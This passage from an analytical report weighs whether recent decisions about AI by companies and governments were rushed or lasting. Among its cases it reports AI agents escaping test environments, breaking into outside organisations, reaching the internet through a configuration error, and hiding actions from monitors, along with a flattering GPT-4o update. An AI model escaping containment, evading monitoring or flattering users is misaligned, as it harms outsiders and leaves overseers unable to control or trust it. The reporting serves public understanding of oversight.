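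Revising a rule also depends on having information about how it works. The drug law requires companies to produce evidence about each drug, and the regulator can sometimes see from that evidence where its own demands are too strict or too lax. The Dangerous Dogs Act has no comparable source of evidence. According to the Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act*, everyone the committee consulted agreed that accurate data on dog bites were badly lacking. After more than thirty years, the Act's supporters and critics still argue over hospital figures that were not collected to test it.

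Luck played a part in every case. Congress was lucky that the bill available in 1962 covered drug testing as well as prices. Russia invaded Ukraine in the year Germany's last reactors were due to close, which was bad luck for Germany. But luck is not the whole explanation, because the estimated damage from coal smoke covers years before the invasion.

People also disagree about which rules belong in which group. Econlib treats the financial regulation that followed the 2008 crash as another example of the ratchet, while Chatham House treats it as an example of how to reform after a crisis. Both agree that it lasted, so a rule's survival isn't evidence that it was a mistake. The second premise is worrying only when a rule is both bad and hard to remove.

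### What the famous cases cannot show

Writers remember the 2001 authorisation and the Dangerous Dogs Act because they went badly or stayed in force, so these cases are as biased a sample as the list of past technopanics. Writers rarely discuss hurried rules that expired quietly, or that worked well enough for everyone to forget how they began.

Nobody can observe what law the same legislature would have passed in a calm year, but Germany offers the closest comparison. Its 2002 law to phase out nuclear power followed no accident, and it led towards much the same end as the 2011 law. On that evidence, haste changed the timing of the German exit more than its direction. Britain offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Its government has had decades to drop the dog breed ban introduced in the panic of 1991 and has kept it, so that panic doesn't explain why the ban is still in force.

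These cases also cannot show how often temporary rules outlive their purpose, because the American authorisation, the German exit law and the British dog ban all lacked an expiry date. To estimate that fairly, a researcher would list every emergency rule a legislature passed in some period, including the unremarkable ones, and count how many were still in force years after the emergency ended.

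## How AI companies have decided under pressure

The third premise is that people are already making decisions about AI in fear and haste. Fear of falling behind pushes the companies that build and use AI to launch or adopt systems before checking them properly, and fear after an incident pushes them to stop. To judge a decision made under either fear, it helps to know what triggered it, how long it took, whether the company could reverse it, and what happened next.

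### Launches with a rival in view

The best-known rushed launch is Google's chatbot Bard. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about 100 billion dollars in market value the day Reuters reported the error. Bloomberg later reported that staff who tried Bard had urged Google not to launch it, and that a senior manager had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that the company's leaders had made the decision to go ahead with a limited, experimental launch.

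Google was afraid of losing its search business, but its search revenue kept growing in the years that followed. It probably had more time to release its chatbot, Bard, than it thought, though nobody can know what would have happened if it had waited a year. Bard ran on Google's own computers, so Google could have switched it off at any time, but the launch's effect on the race with Microsoft was harder to reverse. Google kept improving Bard and renamed it Gemini in 2024.

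Reports of shortened safety testing suggest that similar pressure continued. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation may make testing for known dangers more efficient, but a tester who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

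The same month, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days. Haste was less to blame for this mistake than for Bard. By OpenAI's account, the update had passed its usual tests and users in a trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. Another week might not have helped, because the testers had already given the company the warning it needed.

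AI companies sometimes put safety checks ahead of competition. Only days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic's safety team warned that the model might give dangerously detailed help with biological weapons. According to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Amodei told staff to take whatever time they needed to assess the risk. The model turned out to be less dangerous than the team had feared.

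OpenAI also slowed down for the one launch of this period that it could not have reversed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In March OpenAI announced that it would publish an open model of its own. It postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and Altman explained that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. Competitive pressure may well have prompted the decision to publish, but OpenAI did not release the model until August, and it used some of that time to test what a malicious user could do by retraining it.

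### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

Before acknowledging the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had already stopped and restarted one model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited use by OpenAI's own staff, in ways existing tests did not cover. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

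OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was much broader. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Over the following weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

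OpenAI paused only "some aspects" of training, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to check its safeguards, and it moved safety research to the more secure systems first. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, the largest run was still on hold, and a significant number of projects involving its next model, Astra, had not yet moved.

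Whether this counts as a decision made in fear depends partly on the second trigger, OpenAI's preliminary evidence that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which covered the company's briefing, reported that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply as a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to raise those standards and to prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

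OpenAI's measures fit the problem, though the company has an obvious reason to present its response as planned. After the agents escaped from a test environment, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly. It also extended its monitoring to work it had previously left out, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Such a rule lets people stop quickly without having to invent a policy during a crisis.

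The new controls didn't prevent another failure. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

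OpenAI appears to have learned a good deal in those 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded in several ways. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its networks. It also reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the resulting approach as building an offline world for the models.

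The pause did much worse on who decides when it ends. OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough, and it announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after training had resumed and too late for outsiders to object beforehand. Outsiders had some reason to want a say. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

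On 28 September, while that pause was still in force, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns among OpenAI's own researchers, and reports that the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt is easy to reverse, since OpenAI still has the model and can release it once the company is satisfied. Holding back a finished product also means giving up revenue, which answers the objection that the training pauses cost OpenAI little because customers never saw them.

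Other developers also had incidents that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It too paused some of its training environments. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A company afraid of bad publicity may delay the announcement instead of the product. Google's delay meant that for four months nobody outside the company could learn from the mistake.

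### Anthropic's delay, with no incident behind it

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next model by at least six weeks. It moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some reports, including Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead described the postponement as a delayed release.

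Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied both that an incident had prompted Anthropic's decision and that the company had a credible concern that one had occurred. Rumours had circulated the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were overblown.

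Anthropic was under pressure even without an incident. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had declared days earlier that the company was not a safe AI lab. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei could reasonably respond to any of these without panicking.

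The delay does fairly well on the questions that separate pacing from stalling. Pretraining stops while other work continues. Anthropic is using the time to make its weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Mathur reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will review the delay in January and may then extend it. The weak point, as with OpenAI, is that Anthropic will judge its own progress and has not published what result would let training begin. It has given outside evaluators from METR and other organisations access like an employee's, which may make a careless restart harder to hide.

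Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and he put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, six weeks would use up about a ninth to a quarter of that lead. METR's estimate also suggests that six weeks is substantial. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as a year ago, a six-week stop delays as much progress as a three-month stop would have then, although only part of the company's work has stopped.

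Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced, although companies that fear falling behind assume that investors will punish delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, especially with a rumour about a breakthrough circulating, but investors plainly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Amodei also mentioned two less publicised delays. Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous content, and it had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable and calls for legislation to set the pace for everyone. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause, which gives it a reason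 to prefer rules that also bind its competitors.

### Businesses that skip their own checks

Far more companies decide whether to use frontier models than build them. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* quotes a survey by the accounting firm EY (2026), released on 15 September, in which 47 percent of US AI leaders admitted that their organisation had "bypassed its AI governance process for urgent deployments".

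That wording matters because a deployment can be urgent for a good reason, such as closing a security hole. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) paraphrases the finding as bypassing the process to deploy AI faster, which sounds much worse. The figure also combines companies that skipped a single review with companies that skip reviews every week. It doesn't measure how dangerous the systems were or whether anyone reviewed them later.

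*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a blog post by an AI governance consultant, reports that EY surveyed only 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over a billion dollars. Even if EY had picked them at random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 40 to 54 percent. It is also unclear whether the 47 percent covers everyone surveyed or only the 91 percent whose companies were trying out or using AI agents. EY sells risk and assurance services, so it benefits from bad news about governance. Still, executives have little reason to invent an embarrassing admission, so the survey is reasonable evidence that the practice is common in large American companies.

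In the same survey, 92 percent of companies that put an AI deployment through a formal assurance review found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews went on to change decisions. If that is right, companies that skip a review miss an effective check, which makes this finding more useful than the first to anyone designing a delay.

Other surveys help to explain the hurry. Of the 100 AI leaders in Britain who took part in an IBM study, 73 percent thought their company's AI plans were at risk of falling behind competitors, and 77 percent thought risk and compliance processes slowed them down, according to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*. In a February poll of 500 leaders in the US technology industry, EY (2026) found that 85 percent put speed to market first and dealt with risks as they arose. The only alternative offered was apparently exhaustive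 vetting beforehand, so the figure probably exaggerates their recklessness.

Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies around the world, commissioned by the technology consultancy Avanade. Only 26 percent ranked deploying AI as quickly as possible among their highest priorities, while 45 percent said the same of strong governance and responsible use. Among companies that had deployed AI at speed, 46 percent had run into security, privacy or compliance problems. Without the equivalent figure for slower companies, this doesn't show that speed caused the problems.

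Among adopters, fear after an incident seems to be the weaker of the two. IBM surveyed more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, and eight in ten said an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Only 40 percent of those organisations had changed their AI governance in response, a low share if executives had been panicking about incidents. When deployment runs ahead of governance, 56 percent carry on within agreed risk limits and about a third wait until governance is ready, according to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026).

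Most of these decisions also look reversible. In a survey of 1,500 IT leaders for Cloudera, which sells data software, 98 percent of organisations had withdrawn an AI deployment because of errors or unexpected behaviour. Cloudera's regional head for Africa pointed out, in ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, that a company can only pull back a deployment that it is watching. EY (2026) reported in December that 52 percent of 1,754 business and government leaders monitored most or all of their AI agents live, and that 65 percent could halt an agent immediately. Some 19 percent of the organisations let agents sign and execute contracts, and switching off an agent does not cancel the contracts it has already signed.

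### Job cuts that employers took back

Job cuts may be the most lasting decision a company makes when it adopts AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in customer service, saying an AI voice system had reduced calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. It could do so because only weeks had passed and most of the people were still available.

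Klarna, a Swedish payments company, claimed in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. About a year later, its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Realtid reported that the company was backing down and considering new hires. Klarna had presented the change as a way to save money, so the case is an example of overconfidence more than fear.

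These two cases don't show how often employers reverse such cuts. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39 percent of business leaders had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55 percent of those thought they had made wrong decisions in doing so. Orgvue benefits from this result because its customers are companies that want to avoid such mistakes. Leaders who regret a cut also may not reverse it. And some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, in which case rehiring is weak evidence about the technology.

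### Few decisions were both rushed and lasting

| Decision | Trigger | Time taken | Reversible? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google launches Bard, 2023 | ChatGPT's success | About ten weeks to the announcement | Yes | Embarrassing error, then years of improvement |
| OpenAI shortens tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | Launch date | About a week of testing | Yes | Launched on schedule |
| Anthropic takes more time over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Late safety warning | Days | Yes | Risk lower than feared |
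| OpenAI updates GPT-4o, 2025 | Good results in user trials | Usual testing | Yes | Withdrawal began within four days |
| OpenAI publishes open weights, 2025 | Probably DeepSeek | About four months | No | Copies remain available |
| Commonwealth Bank cuts 45 jobs, 2025 | Expected savings from AI | Unclear | Yes, for a while | Reversed within weeks |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Hugging Face incident and evidence about Astra | Immediate for the riskiest work | Yes | Two-week training pause ended |
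| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Model reached the internet | Days at most | Yes | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers' concerns | Unclear | Yes | Held back for safety reasons |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Higher safety standard | Unclear | Yes | Review due in January |

None of the ten decisions in the table was clearly both rushed and permanent. The launch of Bard comes closest, because of its effect on the race between companies. That launch, the week of testing for GPT-4o and the bank's job cuts look rushed. OpenAI's pauses were fast too, but a company whose agents are attacking outsiders has a real deadline. The only decision that nobody can undo is the publication of open weights, and OpenAI took longer over that than over most of its launches.

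Ten cases that made the news are a poor sample, and they over-represent companies that admit mistakes. The decisions most likely to be hurried and lasting would be hard to see from outside. For example, an AI company might let a new model help build its successor, or an insurer might lay off a department without press coverage. Going by the EY figure, many adopters seem to have cut corners, and some of those shortcuts may have created dependence that will become visible only in a few years.

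The two fears also seem to fade differently. OpenAI complained that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and for as long as a pause lasts, the developer has a strong reason to resume. A successful launch brings in money and customers, which give the company a reason to continue. A developer left to itself is therefore likely to end a hasty restriction too early, and more likely to keep a hasty release in place.

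## How governments have decided about AI under pressure

So far, governments' hasty decisions about AI have rarely been hard to undo. We might have expected otherwise, because a government, unlike a developer, loses no obvious income while a restriction lasts. But the officials who acted fastest could also reverse their decisions without anyone else's approval, and usually did so within months. Legislatures can make lasting decisions, but they have mostly been slow.

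### Two bans that officials soon lifted

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in early January 2023, about five weeks after its release. Officials feared that the chatbot would harm pupils' learning and give them wrong answers. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block and blamed it partly on "knee-jerk fear", an unusually plain admission of panic from an official. The block did little harm because schools could ask for an exemption and pupils could still use ChatGPT at home, but that access also means it cannot have prevented much cheating.

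Italy's data-protection authority had a more specific reason to act. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Eleven days later the authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italians' data. It also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

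Within two weeks the authority published a list of conditions and gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet most of them. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The first order was hasty, but the list turned an open-ended ban into a pause with public terms. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. They also found more interest in tools for getting around the block.

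### Europe's slow law and its later delay

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft contained no requirements for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November, partly to protect their own AI companies, and negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks.

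Legislators therefore wrote this part of the Act faster, and under more pressure, than the rest. It is also one of the easier parts to correct. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared.

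The Act's high-risk duties cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Companies were supposed to comply by 2 August 2026, but the technical standards they needed were late, and industry wanted more time. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to the National Law Review, the delay took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028.

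This delay is closer to pacing than to stalling. It has end dates, after which the duties will apply automatically, and it gives the standards bodies time to finish their work. But a legislature that has postponed a deadline once can do so again, and companies that spent money to comply on time may be slower to prepare for the next one.

### An order, a suspension and an accord

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the first version of its Mythos model was too good at hacking for a general release, and offered it only to selected companies so they could strengthen their defences. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary government review of new models. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as an apparent reaction to the hacking risks of frontier models. If Mythos was the trigger,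 the response took about two months. The order also ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Less than two weeks later, the administration demanded a licence anyway. Its June ban on Mythos also covered Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public days before. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June, signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. The order required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic took both offline for users worldwide.

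The government acted because one of its trusted partners, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Fable was available to the public again from the next day, but access to Mythos 5 was restored only for vetted American organisations.

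The suspension looks hasty, since officials had just rejected licensing and the model had been public for only days. But distrust of Anthropic may have played a part alongside fear, by lowering the evidence officials needed to act against it. In March the Defence Secretary had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was fighting him in court.

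Neither side has explained what technical changes satisfied the department, so other developers cannot tell what would get their own models suspended. The episode also affected later releases. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and other models in late June, it agreed to a similar government request to release them first to a small group of trusted partners, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". This resembles the ratchet Higgs described.

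By autumn the administration was moving in the other direction. On 29 September, while OpenAI's second training pause was still in force, Trump signed a one-page accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the accord has four layers: companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities, an internal team checks the monitoring, outside auditors check it again, and an independent board committee reads their reports. The accord includes no penalties for ignoring any of this.

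A voluntary accord is easy to abandon but can still have lasting effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. The paper also discusses an executive order, issued the same day, that directs federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The new name changes no law, but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. If Congress adopted that definition, existing AI laws might cover different products.

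Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, but nobody has to act on the report.

### Lasting decisions urged by fear of China

The clearest attempt at a lasting decision came from people who feared too much regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China win the AI race. The bill passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, later admitted she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill if she had. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

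The bar had an end date, but ten years is a very long time in AI. ChatGPT was less than three years old at the time. A state that discovered a new harm in 2027 would have had to wait until 2035 or persuade Congress to act. The clause didn't require Congress to write national rules in the meantime, or require anyone to study whether the state laws were doing damage. It would have been a clear case of stalling, although its supporters presented it as a way to move faster. Efforts to block state AI laws continued after the vote. Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge them in court, and members of Congress still disagree about whether federal rules should override them.

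Fear of China can also build support for restrictions. In November 2026 a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, strengthened support in both parties for tighter export controls. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers wanted to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, now includes a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely.

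When lawmakers add a permanent ban to a large bill weeks after a scandal, they come close to making a permanent decision in a panic. But the bills themselves were already before Congress, and a ban is easier to reverse than a sale. Lau and colleagues also report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, though none had shipped by then. Approving the sales was the less reversible choice, and officials made it without a crisis to hurry them.

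### A pause joined to a permanent ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most drastic AI bill before Congress. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced it on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its Astra model (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

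The July break-in gave Sanders an occasion for his September bill, but he already wanted a halt. In March he had introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The September bill is therefore better evidence of a settled view than of panic.

The Act combines a pause on advanced AI with a ban on superintelligence. The pause would apply to systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. European law places extra duties on developers at that threshold, while the Act would stop development. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. Casar stressed that it would not cover all AI systems.

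The bill defines superintelligence as a system that either surpasses human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

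| Question | The pause | The ban |
|---|---|---|
| What stops, and what continues? | Nobody may train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Smaller systems continue. | Nobody may build or deploy superintelligence, or systems with the precursor traits. Other AI continues. |
| What is to be learned? | How to test and license advanced AI | Nothing in particular |
| Who decides at the end? | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Congress and the president |
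| By when? | When the department is fully staffed and has set its rules | No date |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The pause continues | The ban continues |

The pause has a stated purpose and a condition for ending, but no date. A new department could take a long time to become "fully staffed". The US Department of Homeland Security took over most of its component agencies a little over three months after Congress created it in 2002, but those agencies already existed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after the 2010 law that created it, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director for another two years because many senators objected to the bureau's structure. Senators could prolong the AI pause by blocking nominees in the same way, or a president could end it early by declaring the department staffed before it was able to test anything.

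The pause could also hinder safety work. Developers often retrain a model to remove a dangerous behaviour, and a rule against modifying or fine-tuning covered systems would seem to prohibit this. OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, let some safety research continue. After the pause, developers would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model.

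It is hard to tell exactly what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban. When Sanders and Casar summarised their plan on 3 September, they defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later covered only systems that exceed human abilities across most of those tasks. This is a large difference, because the first version would have banned systems that only matched people. The narrower definition is better, but a definition that changes so much in three weeks is a weak basis for a permanent law.

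The precursor traits could matter even more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among the bill's criteria the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computers without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have already shown that they can get into secured computers. A ban that seems to be about future machines might therefore apply to models that companies use now.

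Some of the penalties would also be irreversible. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. People could go to prison for up to 20 years. If Congress later decided the definition was too broad, it could change the law, but it could not easily restore a dissolved company.

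The sponsors think the danger justifies all this. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites the summer's break-ins and the nearly two weeks OpenAI took to discover the July incident. It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop if their models outran their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its two-week training pause 16 days earlier. But that pause covered only some training, and Anthropic had withdrawn its own pledge, so the complaint that voluntary promises are unreliable has some merit.

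Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They included a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer said he was speaking for himself and thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

The critics' main objection is that other countries would keep developing AI. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry sets its own level of risk, which is a good argument for regulation but doesn't address what China would do. Under the bill, the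 new department would work with the State Department on international agreements, but the pause would begin before any were reached.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". One possible example is an AI evaluation bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems for testing, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

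The pause is easier to defend than the ban, and most of its faults are fixable. Congress could set a deadline for the rules, say who judges whether the department is ready, and let developers make safety repairs in the meantime. The ban needs a stronger argument because it gives up the chance to decide later. That may be worthwhile to someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but not to someone who thinks it could be made safe. The sponsors would have a stronger case if they put the pause and the ban in separate bills, since legislators could then support the pause without accepting the ban.

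### The new Congress

The Democrats' victory in November made AI legislation more likely, but it did not let them pass whatever they like. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Any law that restricts AI will therefore need some Republican support, and a law that Trump opposes will need much more.

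Polls differ on how much voters cared about AI. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Republican pollster quoted earlier put AI at one percent of what drove votes. Both figures can be right, since a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about the cost of living. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone worried about an electricity bill would count the same as someone worried about extinction.

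Voters also restricted data centres in dozens of places through local ballot measures. Crowell & Moring counted over 40 restrictive measures that passed. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites figures from Tom's Hardware of roughly 45 measures on the ballot, with about 33 restrictive ones passing. Crowell & Moring's count is close to the Tom's Hardware total for all measures on the ballot, so it may include some that failed. According to Landes, voters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence that they want to ban superintelligence.

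Some Democrats want to move very quickly. Yassamin Ansari, a congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause, regulation and the superintelligence ban to top the agenda on "day 1". Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI development should be considered a national emergency. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Lawmakers had not agreed whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

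The FRONTIER Act has a better chance of passing than the Sanders bill because it has sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has been rewriting the bill to leave stricter state laws in force and to add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him.

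An emergency power like this could be abused, as the Fable episode suggests. But if Congress writes the power into law in advance, it can define the danger, limit how long an order lasts and let the developer appeal. Lutnick had to adapt an export rule poorly suited to the problem.

### Panic or inaction?

| Decision | Trigger | Time taken | Reversible? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
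| New York City schools block ChatGPT, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | About five weeks | Yes | Lifted after about four months |
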